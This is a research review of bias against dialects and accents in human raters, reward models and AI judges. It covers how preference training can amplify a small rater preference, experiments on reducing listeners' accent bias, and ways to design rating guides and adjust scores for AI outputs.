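When judges score one answer at a time, answers in unfamiliar languages can score higher than those in English. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight reward models and AI judges the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Hindi and Hebrew were among the highest scorers, and English, French and Italian among the lowest. The gap was about half a point on the judges' five-point scale. The researchers suggest that models give higher scores when they are uncertain what good writing looks like in a language. For reward models, the gap may be partly arbitrary, because the questions were in different languages too. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which less common languages scored lower, so the direction of the gap isn't settled.

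Leniency of this kind may not extend to dialect. A judge can recognise Hindi as a language with its own rules, but may treat AAE as standard English with mistakes. Kondapally's models rated AAE lower in both settings. Tests of AI judges on dialect should still cover both settings, and should not mention who wrote the text, since AI judges react even more strongly than people to authorship labels.

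### How training can amplify a small preference

Raters' slight preference for one register can nearly eliminate another from a model's output. Suppose raters choose the standard register 57% of the time when quality is equal. The reward model then scores standard answers higher by ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28.

When developers train a language model on these scores, they usually add a penalty for departing from the original model, because otherwise it might learn to write strange text that happens to score well. A common version of this training tries to maximise

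average reward − β × distance from the original model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved. The penalty weight, β, sets how much that movement costs. The mathematically best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaling affects both registers equally, so it cancels out of the odds:

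new odds of the non-standard register = old odds × e^(−reward gap/β)

If the original model uses the non-standard register in 20% of its answers, the old odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. With a β of 0.1, the exponent is −2.8 and the odds shrink to 0.25 × 0.06, or about 0.015. The register now appears in about 1.5% of answers. The result depends heavily on the penalty weight:

| Penalty weight (β) | Share of answers in the non-standard register after training |
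|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 0.3 | 8.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.1% |

When β is 1, training reproduces the raters' preference, so a model that started with an even split between registers would end up using the standard one 57% of the time. When β is 0.1, training amplifies that slight preference, and the same model would use the standard register 94% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to over-rating. In Juzek and Ward's second experiment, readers preferred overused words 52.4% of the time. If that preference is real, a β of 0.1 would raise the share of abstracts rich in such words from 20% to about 40%.

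The example assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, that the gap is the same for every request, and that training reaches the best possible solution. In practice, developers often stop training earlier, which preserves more of the register. They may also rescale the rewards, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Many now train partly on tasks with checkable answers, where a program can reward a correct result in any register.

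Rewarding quality as well as the standard register doesn't protect the non-standard one. If both registers have the same share of good answers, training favours the good answers in each, and the odds between registers shift by the same amount as they would without the quality reward. The non-standard register would remain more common if its answers were more often correct, or if raters preferred it for some requests, such as a text message to a friend.

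The result also depends on how the original 20% is distributed. The calculation assumes that the model answers any given question in the non-standard register one time in five. If it instead always used that register for a fifth of its users and never for the rest, training would have no standard answers to favour for that fifth, and the share would stay at 20%. Real models probably fall somewhere in between. Neither Mire nor Yang trained a language model on the scores they studied, so their results don't show how much dialect disappears in practice.

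## Which methods have reduced accent bias in listeners?

The best-supported method is a short warning that listeners read just before they rate a speaker. In one German experiment, a warning cut the gap between ratings of strong and weak accents by roughly 60%. Other warnings have made no measurable difference, and the researchers collected ratings in the same session as the warning, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. One experiment suggested that hearing more of an accent could reduce bias, but another team repeated it and found no effect.

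### Five interventions compared

*Reducing bias through training*, from the Accent Bias in Britain project, describes the project's test of five strategies that psychologists had suggested for reducing discrimination. In the test, 480 members of the public each heard three candidates for an entry-level job at a law firm, each answering one interview question. One candidate spoke Received Pronunciation (RP), one Multicultural London English and one Estuary English. Listeners rated the answer and the candidate's expert knowledge and chances of succeeding as a lawyer, among other things. Before listening, five groups received different material meant to reduce bias, and a sixth received none.

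| Strategy | What listeners read or had to do | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Raising awareness | Learn that accent bias exists | They notice their first reaction and correct it |
| Identifying irrelevant information | Commit to a specific rule, such as taking no notice if a candidate has an accent | A plan made in advance is easier to follow |
| Committing to fairness | Commit to agreed, objective criteria | Clear criteria leave less room for a general impression |
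| Increasing accountability | Expect to justify their decisions | People think harder when they must give reasons |
| Appealing to multiculturalism | Read about the benefits of diversity | A different accent may seem an advantage |

Of the five strategies, raising awareness reduced the gap between RP and the London accents the most, and the most consistently. The other four helped only with some listeners or some candidates. None made the bias worse.

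The awareness text was only five sentences long. It told listeners that British interviewers tend to rate standard accents more favourably, called this "accent bias", and asked them to concentrate on the candidate's knowledge and skills. Because the text combined a fact with an instruction, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

The team doesn't appear to have published the size of any of these effects. Accent Bias in Britain's *Methodology overview* describes a second survey, in which 300 people received the same interventions and heard three recordings in a fixed order. This survey was meant to examine race as well as accent, but the team doesn't seem to have published its results either. The project has archived the raw data from both surveys, so other researchers could calculate the effect sizes.

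Without them, the ranking of the five strategies is hard to trust. Each group had about 80 people. In the project's national survey, listeners rated RP 0.2 points out of 10 higher than the London accents on hireability, with a standard deviation of about 2. If one listener's ratings of different candidates had a correlation of 0.5, the average gap in a group of 80 would have a standard error of about 0.22 points, and the difference between two groups' gaps would have a standard error of about 0.32. An experiment of this size would usually fail to detect the effect of a warning that removed a 0.2-point gap completely.

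The gap may have been larger this time because ratings depend heavily on the individual voice. In the national survey, listeners placed one speaker of Multicultural London English among the best candidates and another among the worst. With only three candidates, the choice of speaker could have made the gap large enough for a warning to produce a visible reduction, in which case the result might not hold for other voices.

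The other four strategies also began by warning people about accent bias, then added other material. It would be odd if that material made the warning less effective. It may have distracted people, but with groups this small, the differences between strategies are at least as likely to be due to chance.

Levon and colleagues recommend raising awareness partly because it is simple, which is reasonable because nothing shows that the longer versions work better. Accent Bias in Britain also offers a 15-minute tutorial with videos and a quiz, described in its *Training for employers*. But the experiment tested a short text, so it provides little evidence about the tutorial.

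### Other warnings

In *Shedding New Light on the Evaluation of Accented Speakers* (Roessel, Schoel and colleagues, 2019), 139 students in Germany rated a German applicant for a professorship who presented in English. Each student heard either a strong German accent or a weak one. Half of the students read ordinary instructions. The other half also read that most candidates weren't speaking their native language and that research had found accents to bias people's impressions. They were asked not to rely on feelings or stereotypes.

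If the four groups were about the same size, the test statistics imply that, under ordinary instructions, students rated the strong accent about 1.0 standard deviations below the weak one for hireability. After the warning, the gap was about 0.4. The smaller gap was not statistically significant, but the reduction also narrowly missed significance (p = .06). The warning probably helped, but the true reduction could be larger or much smaller.

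The warning raised students' ratings of the strong accent by about 1.1 standard deviations and of the weak accent by about 0.4, although the second increase could be due to chance. Some of the change may have been leniency rather than closer attention to what the candidates said, because being told that candidates are speaking a foreign language is a reason to make allowances for all of them.

In their second experiment, Lev-Ari and Keysar warned listeners about the effort of understanding speech instead of about prejudice. They told 27 native English speakers that they were studying whether speech that is hard to understand is less likely to be believed. Listeners heard five trivia statements in a row from each speaker, then rated how difficult that speaker was to follow. The table shows how true listeners thought the statements were, marked on the same 14 cm line as in the first experiment.

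| | Native speakers | Mild accent | Heavy accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no warning | 7.59 | 6.95 | 6.84 |
| Second experiment, with warning | 7.47 | 7.52 | 6.90 |

Belief in speakers with mild accents rose by 0.57 cm, while belief in speakers with heavy accents hardly changed. The researchers conclude that listeners managed to correct for a mild accent but not for a heavy one. That would be discouraging, since people with heavy accents have the most to gain from a correction. But the pattern is strange if listeners were deliberately adjusting their answers, because the heavy accents were the obvious ones to adjust for.

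Another change in the design might explain this. The first experiment mixed the speakers' statements together, while the second played each speaker's statements in a block. Listeners may get used to a mild accent after five statements in a row, but not a heavy one. The researchers caution against comparing the two experiments directly, and a fair test would randomly assign listeners to hear the warning or not.

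A video about accent bias had no significant effect on listeners' ratings in *The Effect of Awareness Raising on Reducing Negative Attitudes*, a master's thesis from the Netherlands. Its 148 participants rated a lectureship applicant who spoke English with a weak or moderate Dutch accent. Half first watched the three-minute video, which was narrated by a multilingual non-native speaker and meant to encourage empathy. Participants rated the moderate accent lower than the weak one whether or not they had seen the video.

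An experiment with 148 people has only about an even chance of detecting a reduction in the gap as large as the German one. But it would almost certainly have detected a general rise in ratings like the one among the German students, so the video seems to have had less effect than the German text. The German text told people what to do in the task they were about to start, and the British statement also included an instruction, while the video mostly gave information. This difference could be why the two texts worked and the video didn't, but no experiment has compared a text and a video directly.

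Attempts to bias listeners for or against a speaker don't always change their ratings. An earlier study reported that native English speakers could be biased in either direction when they rated non-native speech. Brown, Tusmagambet and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for the “native” speaker*, ran a preregistered version online, publishing their plan before they collected the data, and did not reproduce the result.

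Some biases also persist after a warning because people can't tell how much to adjust. Viewers who knew that poor video and sound might affect their judgement still gave lower ratings to job candidates in bad recordings.

### Can listeners correct too much?

Some listeners correct for accent bias without being warned about it. *Modern Notions of Accent-ism* (Roessel, Schoel and Stahlberg, 2020) reviews a mock trial in which Americans judged a foreign-accented speaker more favourably than a native one when assigning blame. The researchers also measured automatic reactions with an implicit association test, which times how quickly people pair voices with good or bad words. People whose automatic reactions to the foreign accent were more negative gave the foreign-accented speaker better deliberate ratings, as though they had noticed a bias and overcompensated.

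The reviewers found something similar in seven of their own unpublished experiments, with 787 people in Germany. Foreign accents did not significantly disadvantage speakers overall, and the average result slightly favoured the accented speakers. In samples totalling 496 people, at least 90% scored high on a questionnaire about wanting to avoid prejudice against speakers with accents.

This could explain why the warning worked in the 2019 experiment. The students were Germans listening to other Germans speak English, and people rarely worry about being prejudiced against their own group. The warning may have made them worry about prejudice as they already would have with a foreign speaker. If so, a warning might have less effect on listeners who already worry about being prejudiced, or might lead them to rate speakers too highly.

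None of the warnings described here made listeners prefer the accented speaker. But equal average ratings are a poor test of whether a correction is accurate, because a listener could close the gap by adding a point to every accented candidate's rating while still failing to tell a good answer from a bad one. In Roessel's first experiment, better arguments made no difference when the accent was strong. The warning experiment used only the better arguments, so it can't show whether warned listeners paid more attention to content.

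Listeners also have to concentrate to correct for accent bias. In one experiment in the review, they showed little bias in quiet conditions and more with background noise. The bias also shrank when the researchers drew attention to the speakers' ethnicity. The reviewers suggest that people find it easier to correct for bias against a group they recognise than for a vague feeling that speech takes effort to understand. In another experiment, customers rated non-native service agents lower than native ones only when the service had gone badly, perhaps because the bad result gave them an excuse to do so.

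Changing automatic reactions is harder than changing ratings. The review cites a large project that tested nine ways of altering people's automatic associations, and any effects had disappeared after a day. A warning is meant to help people override those associations, so it doesn't need to change them. But someone who hears it once in a training course may not remember it during an interview months later. Accent Bias in Britain advises employers to show recruiters the statement just before they interview. This seems sensible, although no study has measured how often people need to see it.

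### Hearing more of the accent

If accents lower ratings because they take effort to understand, practice listening to them should help. The main evidence is Grabka and Lev-Ari's experiment with Polish accents, published as a journal article in 2021 under the names Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari. Half of the listeners first heard eight short stories, each from a different Polish-accented speaker, while the other half heard British speakers. All of them then rated trivia statements in both accents from 0 (false) to 100 (true), and finally wrote down eight sentences spoken in a Polish accent.

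Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, repeated this with the same recordings and a preregistered plan. They recruited 222 people in England through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the answers of 216. They also calculated averages from the original data, which allows a direct comparison:

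| | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| British lead in belief, after British stories | 22.3 points | At most 1.6 points |
| British lead in belief, after Polish stories | 14.2 points | At most 1.6 points |
| Polish-accented words transcribed correctly out of 60, after British stories | 36.0 | 50.5 |
| Polish-accented words transcribed correctly out of 60, after Polish stories | 51.7 | 50.1 |

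In the original study, hearing Polish-accented stories reduced the gap in belief between British and Polish speakers by about 8 points, or 36%. About two-thirds of the reduction came from greater belief in the Polish speakers and the rest from less belief in the British ones. In the replication, there was no gap to reduce, as all four averages fell between 53.2 and 54.8. The results stayed the same when Barlow and colleagues excluded anyone who had been slow, had studied Polish or had a mostly non-British social circle.

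Listeners in the replication also reported how far they agreed with stereotypes about Polish migrants, such as the claim that they take jobs from English people. Those who agreed more believed all the statements they heard slightly less, whatever the speaker's accent. Stereotypes therefore didn't explain any distrust of Polish speakers in particular.

Barlow and colleagues point out that their result doesn't refute the effort explanation. Their listeners understood the Polish accent about equally well whichever stories they heard first, and nearly as well as the practised listeners in the original study. People who already understand an accent have little to gain from practice. The two studies' participants may have differed in how much accented English they heard in daily life. The original researchers recruited through contacts, mailing lists and social media, and many of their listeners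 worked in the public sector, including the police. The replication also required headphones and a sound check, which may have made the speech clearer.

The original result has weaknesses too. Relative to the scale, the 22-point gap is more than four times as large as the one Lev-Ari and Keysar found in 2010, and most other teams have found no gap. The transcription test used sentences from the Polish-accented stories, so one group had already heard those recordings. Some of that group's advantage could come from memory rather than a better understanding of the accent, which weakens the claim that improved comprehension explained 90% of the effect on belief.

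FORRT's *Exposing Individuals to Foreign Accent Increases their Trust*, an entry in a database of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the study. One success and one failure of about equal size don't settle whether exposure can increase trust, but they suggest that British listeners in general would gain little from hearing eight stories in a Polish accent.

Exposure has better support as a way to improve comprehension. In *Exploring effects of social information on talker-independent accent adaptation*, McLaughlin and Van Engen (2023) played listeners Cantonese-accented sentences from three speakers, with background noise. These listeners then understood a fourth speaker better than people without the training did. Whether they had seen East Asian or White faces during the training made no difference. The experiment measured only comprehension, so it can't show whether listeners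 would also have rated the speaker higher.

### Contact and perspective-taking

Meeting someone with an accent gives people practice listening to it and a chance to form an opinion of the speaker as an individual. *Mitigating U.S. Undergraduates' Attitudes Toward International Teaching Assistants* (2015) reports two studies in which American students solved problems together with international teaching assistants. Afterwards, the students rated international teaching assistants as better teachers and easier to understand.

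These exercises were cooperative, which matters because contact alone, such as struggling through a term of someone's lectures, doesn't always improve attitudes. Working towards a shared goal may have helped by making the accent familiar, challenging a stereotype or just being enjoyable, but the two studies can't separate these effects. The higher comprehensibility ratings don't show which effect was responsible, because people who like a speaker may report less difficulty without understanding any more words.

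In perspective-taking, listeners imagine or experience the speaker's position. Hansen, Rakić and Steffens (2014), in *When actions speak louder than words*, had some participants talk in a foreign language with someone working for the researchers before assessing job candidates. Participants weren't told that the conversation had anything to do with accents. Those who had the conversation rated candidates with Turkish and standard accents as about equally competent. Those who did not have the conversation rated the Turkish-accented candidates lower.

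This method has an advantage over a warning, because participants who don't know the purpose can't simply give the ratings the researchers seem to want. Struggling for words may remind people that an intelligent person can sound hesitant in a second language. However, the comparison group did nothing beforehand, so a friendly conversation in any language might have had the same effect.

Weyant (2019), in *Reducing Implicit Bias Toward Non-Native Speakers of English Via Perspective Taking*, used a short implicit association test to measure the effect of a perspective-taking exercise. People who did the exercise showed no significant bias. But the test measured attitudes toward Hispanic people, and participants didn't rate anyone's speech. Such effects disappeared quickly in the project with nine interventions, so this is weak evidence that the exercise would change a hiring decision.

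### How language tests train their raters

Two examiners may give the same performance in a speaking or writing exam different marks, and the result can decide whether someone gets a visa or a university place. Exam boards usually deal with these differences in three stages. A scoring guide describes what each mark requires. In calibration, examiners score sample performances that already have agreed marks, and discuss or correct any differences. Statisticians may then adjust the final scores for examiners who are unusually strict or lenient.

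A scoring guide can reduce bias by making examiners look for specific things. The best evidence is the grading experiment described in Education Next, where a rubric with specific criteria nearly eliminated the gap between grades for work attributed to Black and White children. That experiment tested racial bias in grading written work, not accent bias. In the British experiment, listeners who committed to objective criteria did not consistently improve. The rubric may have done better because marking each criterion separately is harder than promising to be objective.

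A guide for a speaking test also has to define how pronunciation affects the score. An examiner can reasonably take off marks for words that listeners can't understand. If the guide rewards sounding like a native speaker, careful training will only make examiners penalise accents more consistently.

Calibration mainly makes examiners more consistent. In research on essay raters in the 1990s, Sara Weigle found that training made each rater's marking more predictable, but some raters remained stricter than others. Tom Lumley and Tim McNamara, who studied a speaking test over about 20 months, concluded that the effects of training might not last long. This is why many exam boards calibrate again before each round of marking. Neither study measured whether training reduced accent bias.

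The usual statistical adjustment is the *many-facet Rasch model*. It treats a score as the result of several influences, which it estimates together:

log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores = candidate's ability − task difficulty − rater's severity − difficulty of that step on the scale

If one rater is 1 unit more severe than another, the odds of getting the higher score from the more severe rater are about 2.7 times lower. Once the model has estimated each rater's severity, it can calculate what a candidate would have scored with an average rater.

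This correction makes scores fairer when raters are strict with everyone, but it doesn't remove a bias against one group. In a simplified example with invented scores out of 10, two candidates give equally good answers, one in a standard accent and one in a foreign accent. The correction shifts each rater's scores so that they average 6, the average across all three raters.

| Rater | Standard accent, before and after correction | Foreign accent, before and after correction |
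|---|---|---|
| Lenient with everyone | 7 → 6 | 7 → 6 |
| Strict with everyone | 5 → 6 | 5 → 6 |
| Biased against the foreign accent | 7 → 7 | 5 → 5 |

The third rater's average is already 6, so the correction leaves the two-point penalty unchanged. Statisticians can detect that this rater differs from the others by adding a term to the model for how each rater treats each group. But if all three raters took two points off for the foreign accent, they would agree perfectly, and the model would underestimate the candidate's ability. High agreement between raters is therefore not evidence that they are unbiased.

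Detecting a bias that raters share requires performances whose quality is known independently of their ratings. Matched-guise recordings meet this requirement because the same answer should get the same mark in both accents. *Reverse Linguistic Stereotyping* proposes a related test to screen teachers, job interviewers and immigration officials, in which they hear the same recording paired with different faces. This takes more work than a questionnaire, but it measures what people do rather than what they say about themselves. Some later experiments have found no effect of faces, so anyone using the test to exclude a person would need enough recordings to be sure that a difference in that person's ratings wasn't due to chance.

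### Which method suits which cause?

The table ranks the methods by the strength of the evidence that they reduce accent bias, not by their usefulness for other purposes.

| Method | Cause it mainly addresses | Evidence on accent bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short warning before rating | Stereotypes and expectations | Two positive experiments, one without published figures; no effect from a video |
| 2. Cooperative contact | Effort and stereotypes | Two positive studies of teaching assistants |
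| 3. Speaking a foreign language first | Blaming speakers for being hard to follow | One positive experiment |
| 4. Hearing more of the accent | Effort | One positive experiment and one failed replication |
| 5. Scoring guides and calibration | Any cause that works through a vague overall impression | Indirect, from a rubric that reduced racial bias in grading |
| 6. Correction for severity | None, unless it includes a term for each group | Cannot remove a bias that all raters share |

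The order of the first three methods is debatable. Warnings come first because more than one team has tested them on ratings of job candidates, but contact might produce a larger or longer-lasting change. The foreign-language conversation is the cleverest design and deserves a large preregistered replication.

Warnings are best suited to bias that comes from stereotypes, because a listener who understands every word can still decide to ignore the accent. They seem less suited to bias that comes from the effort of listening, since people can't easily tell how much that effort has affected their opinion. For that, it makes more sense to change what listeners hear or read, for example with the subtitles and transcripts that raised ratings of non-native speakers in earlier experiments. Unlike practice with an accent, these help immediately with a new speaker. They would do little for a listener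 who understands the speaker perfectly well but thinks less of people who talk that way.

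## Which of these methods could be used with people who rate AI outputs?

A short note about dialect makes people less likely to label a text offensive. Asking about accuracy and language separately makes an AI judge better at spotting errors, but hasn't clearly helped ordinary raters. These are the closest tests so far, and neither involved AI answers in dialect. The evidence for other methods, such as rewriting answers or adjusting scores, is less direct.

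### A note about dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied people who label tweets so that software can learn to detect abuse. In two widely used collections, tweets that resembled AAE were more likely to be labeled "offensive" or "abusive" (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35). Software trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. One model wrongly flagged 46% of the AAE tweets that raters had considered harmless, compared with 9% of harmless tweets in English more typical of White Americans.

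Vocabulary is part of the problem. "I saw him yesterday" and "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean the same thing in AAE, but Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, gave the first a score of 6% and the second a score of 95%.

The researchers then asked three groups of online workers to label 1,351 tweets, with five labels per tweet from each group. The first group, of 110 workers, saw only the tweets. The second, of 143, also saw which dialect each tweet was probably in, and the third, of 81, saw the tweets with a line about the author's probable race. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

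| Question | No note | Dialect note | Race note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both notes significantly reduced "yes" answers to the question about other people, but only the race note significantly reduced them for the workers' own reactions. The evidence is a little weaker than you would expect from the number of labels, because each worker labelled dozens of tweets and a few unusual workers could shift a group's average.

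Besides warning workers, the instructions explained that some words are usually harmless in AAE, and the race version included examples with the answers filled in. Workers may have labelled fewer tweets offensive because they had learned what the words meant rather than because they had overcome a prejudice. That would be useful for training raters, since a fact about grammar or vocabulary is easier to apply correctly than a request to be fair.

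The experiment can't show whether the labels became more accurate, because it had no independent measure of which tweets were offensive. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that the workers, about three-quarters of whom were White, may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Workers with that motive might also excuse an abusive tweet. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, warns that notes of this kind can strengthen raters' prejudices instead of suppressing them.

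A dialect note would be accurate for AI answers, unlike a race note, which would falsely imply that a Black author wrote the text. The dialect note could also explain the grammar that raters are most likely to mistake for an error, such as the double negative.

### Choosing raters by their attitudes

Developers might also try to screen out biased raters. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, five of them in AAE. People with more racist beliefs rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which explains less than 1% of the variation. The researchers asked 173 others to rate parts of a set of 571 posts, and the conservative and traditionalist raters in this group found AAE posts more offensive.

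These links are too weak for a questionnaire to identify the raters who would treat AAE unfairly. Hiring by race might not help either, because Black and White raters in the first study did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE. The researchers recorded the raters' race but not whether they spoke AAE.

They also asked how strongly people believed there is one correct way to use English. This belief did not significantly predict ratings of AAE. It might matter more when people rate the quality of an answer, because a grammatical "mistake" seems more relevant to quality than to offence.

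### A short warning

Developers could adapt the five-sentence statement that Accent Bias in Britain recommends to recruiters. A version for raters might read: "People tend to mark down correct answers in dialect or imperfect English, and to miss mistakes in confident, polished ones. Check the content first. Count the style only if it affects what the user asked for." It takes a few seconds to read, so developers could show it at the start of every session.

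The warning needs to mention confident language because a warning about dialect alone would not reduce over-rating. It needs the last sentence because raters should still mark down a slangy letter to a landlord.

The main danger is that raters over-correct and score every dialect answer more generously, including the wrong ones. There is also little evidence that warnings work on listeners, so developers should treat them as an inexpensive first step and test whether they help.

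### Separate questions for correctness and style

Raters who give a single overall score can mix correctness with style. Wu and Aji tested whether asking separately about accuracy, helpfulness and language prevents this. GPT-4 wrote 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions. The answers were about 50 or 100 words long, and some contained factual errors, spelling mistakes or the grammar of an intermediate learner of English. Judges compared the answers in pairs, choosing either the better one overall or the better one on each of the three criteria. The judges included American crowd workers, 20 experts with master's degrees, and GPT-4.

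The results are Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. If one answer type is D points ahead of another, its expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a tie as half a win. The table converts some of the ratings into these shares. The answers in the first two columns of results had no deliberate factual errors, so a perfect judge of accuracy would give 50% in the second of those columns.

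| Judge | Good English beats grammar mistakes, overall | Good English beats grammar mistakes, on accuracy | Correct answer beats one with major factual errors, on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 61% | 56% | 51% |
| Experts | 58% | 65% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 74% | 91% |

Asking GPT-4 to judge accuracy alone removed much, but not all, of its penalty for bad grammar. When judging answers overall, GPT-4 had ranked those with several major factual errors above correct ones with grammar mistakes, but it reversed that order when judging only accuracy.

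The crowd workers seem almost unbiased on accuracy only because they hardly distinguished between answers. They rated short answers with major errors about as accurate as short correct ones. Separate questions can't help raters who don't check the facts. The apparent increase in the experts' bias may be due to chance, because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 possible comparisons. The answers also differed in more than grammar, since GPT-4 wrote each kind separately.

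Even raters who check can let a general impression affect their answers to specific questions, as they did with the off-topic outputs described earlier. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained raters as a partial remedy.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives some support for using trained raters. Three computer science graduates compared original answers with versions that added only superficial material, such as an appeal to authority. Their scores for factual consistency, coherence, completeness and overall quality stayed within 0.3 points of "equivalent" on a five-point scale. But the main text in each pair was identical, which made the match easy to see. Dialect changes the wording throughout, so raters may find it harder to tell whether two answers are equivalent.

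### A rating guide that separates dialect from meaning

The July 2026 paper *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* includes a useful template for such questions. The researchers wanted to stop language models from switching to standard English when they continued a post in African American English (AAE). They used *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal calculations while it writes, to move those calculations towards the pattern they had found for AAE. Three AAE speakers on the research team then compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 posts.

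For each pair, they chose which continuation better kept the writer's dialect and which followed more naturally from the post. The second question included the reminder "Judge meaning and flow here, not dialect." They also marked any AAE that sounded exaggerated or stereotyped. They could answer "About the same" or tick "Cannot judge", so they didn't have to pick one when they had no preference.

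The steered continuation won on dialect in 73% of judgements and lost in 10%. It won on flow in 63% and lost in 11%. Steering may have improved both, or the speakers' approval of the dialect may have influenced their answers about flow. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need some pairs in which the continuation with better dialect made less sense.

Another part of the guide distinguishes posts whose words look offensive but have a harmless meaning from posts whose words are also hostile in meaning. This distinction would have helped the people who labelled "I saw his ass yesterday".

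A guide for AI answers could use four questions:

1. Is everything in the answer correct?
2. Does it do what the user asked?
3. Can the intended reader understand it?
4. Does its register suit the request?

Each question needs a note on what raters should ignore. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), for example, instructs its AI judge not to count "too casual" or a false claim as a defect when scoring fluency.

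Having different people answer the questions about correctness and register would be safer, because one judgement couldn't influence the other. This costs more, since two people must read each answer. Developers must also decide how much each question counts before training a single reward model on the results. That is an advantage, because with one overall score each rater makes that decision privately.

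### Raters who know the variety

A rater who doesn't understand an answer can't judge whether it's correct. In *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024) examined this problem in Arabic, whose regional dialects can be hard for speakers from elsewhere to follow. They used software to score each sentence from 0 to 1 by how far it departed from Modern Standard Arabic. They then checked how often all of a sentence's raters had agreed on its label.

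Keleg and colleagues had 12 sets of labels for tasks such as detecting sarcasm or hate speech, and in eight of them, agreement between raters fell clearly as sentences became more dialectal. The fall was most consistent for labels such as "not sarcastic" and "not offensive". They suggest that a rater can spot an insult from one familiar word but has to understand the whole sentence to rule one out. Rating AI answers may involve the same difficulty, because a rater can notice an obvious mistake without following the whole answer but has to follow all of it to confirm that there are none.

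Lower agreement doesn't prove that ratings were less accurate, and dialect posts may be more ambiguous for other reasons. Two studies that the researchers cite provide more direct evidence. Raters recognised sarcasm more accurately in their own dialect and judged hate speech in it more leniently.

Finding enough raters is the main difficulty. To reduce it, Keleg and colleagues propose that developers send only strongly dialectal texts to speakers of that dialect and let anyone who reads the standard variety judge the rest. Software also identifies the dialect more reliably when a text has many dialect features, so fewer texts would go to the wrong raters.

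Raters need to know the subject as well as the dialect. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), researchers hired 13 AAE speakers through data vendors to rewrite reasoning problems, and chose people with a computer science background for the algorithm problems. A developer who needs AAE speakers who also know medicine to check medical answers will have fewer people to choose from.

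Speakers of a dialect can still have a low opinion of it, so they need the same questions and guidance as everyone else.

### Rewriting answers before rating them

Developers could also remove the difference in register by having a language model rewrite every answer in plain standard English and asking raters to judge only the rewritten versions. This takes only one extra request to a model for each answer.

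The nearest evidence concerns AI judges, which tend to favour their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) changed the style of the answers before the judges scored them. One measure of self-preference fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for a small Llama model and from 3.3% to 1.4% for a larger one, so style seems to explain part of the preference. The study did not test whether changing the style of answers helps human raters or reduces a penalty for dialect.

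However, rewriting can change an answer's meaning. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) contains instructions for removing signs of authorship from peer reviews, including hedges such as "may". Applied to medical advice, the same rule could turn "this drug may interact with alcohol" into "this drug interacts with alcohol". A rater would then judge a claim that the original answer didn't make. A stricter version of the instructions, which turns suggestions into statements of fact, would be useless for answers meant to give advice.

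Tone is also hard to preserve. In the silent-correction paper, a model translated "bull ish bull ish n more bull ish" as "nonsense, nonsense, and more nonsense". The meaning is close, but the joke is weaker. The four AAE speakers who wrote standard versions of texts for *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) found that some had no standard equivalent, and the researchers left these out.

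A model that rewrites an answer may also improve it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors when they asked it to change something else, such as the sentiment. If people or reward models score the new version higher, the corrected spelling may be the reason.

Their solution is to rewrite each answer twice. Suppose a reward model scores an informal answer with typing errors at 4.0. A language model rewrites it formally and corrects the errors, and the score rises to 5.0. The language model then rewrites that version informally, keeping the spelling correct, and the score falls to 4.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that formality adds 1.0 points. Comparing the two rewrites, which both have correct spelling, suggests that it adds 0.4.

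This works if rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and those side effects change the score equally in either style. For dialect, the first condition is doubtful. Models that translate into AAE often exaggerate it or get the grammar wrong, and translating into standard English doesn't introduce the same faults. It would be safer to have AAE speakers write the dialect versions.

People should check a sample of the rewritten answers in any case. In *Mind the Style Gap* (2025), raters scored how well a rewrite preserved the content separately from how well it changed the style. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) adds a useful question for comparisons: if raters ignore the new surface feature, is the answer that was better before the rewrite still better?

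Even a perfect translation into standard English may remove the dialect that the user asked for. If someone requests a text message in AAE, raters can't tell from the translation whether the model followed the request. Developers should therefore use translations only when asking raters about correctness, and show them the original answer for every other question.

### Adjusting the scores afterwards

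LMSYS adjusted its ranking of chatbots for length and formatting. Developers could add a term for register to the same kind of formula to estimate how much more often raters choose an answer because it is in the standard variety. They could then subtract that advantage. Raters would not have to work differently, and a company could use judgements it already has.

As with length, the adjustment can't separate bias from a real difference in quality. If a model makes more mistakes when it writes in dialect, even fair raters would choose its standard answers more often, and subtracting the difference would raise the dialect answers' scores despite their mistakes. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with its adjustment for tone, since cheerful answers may also be better.

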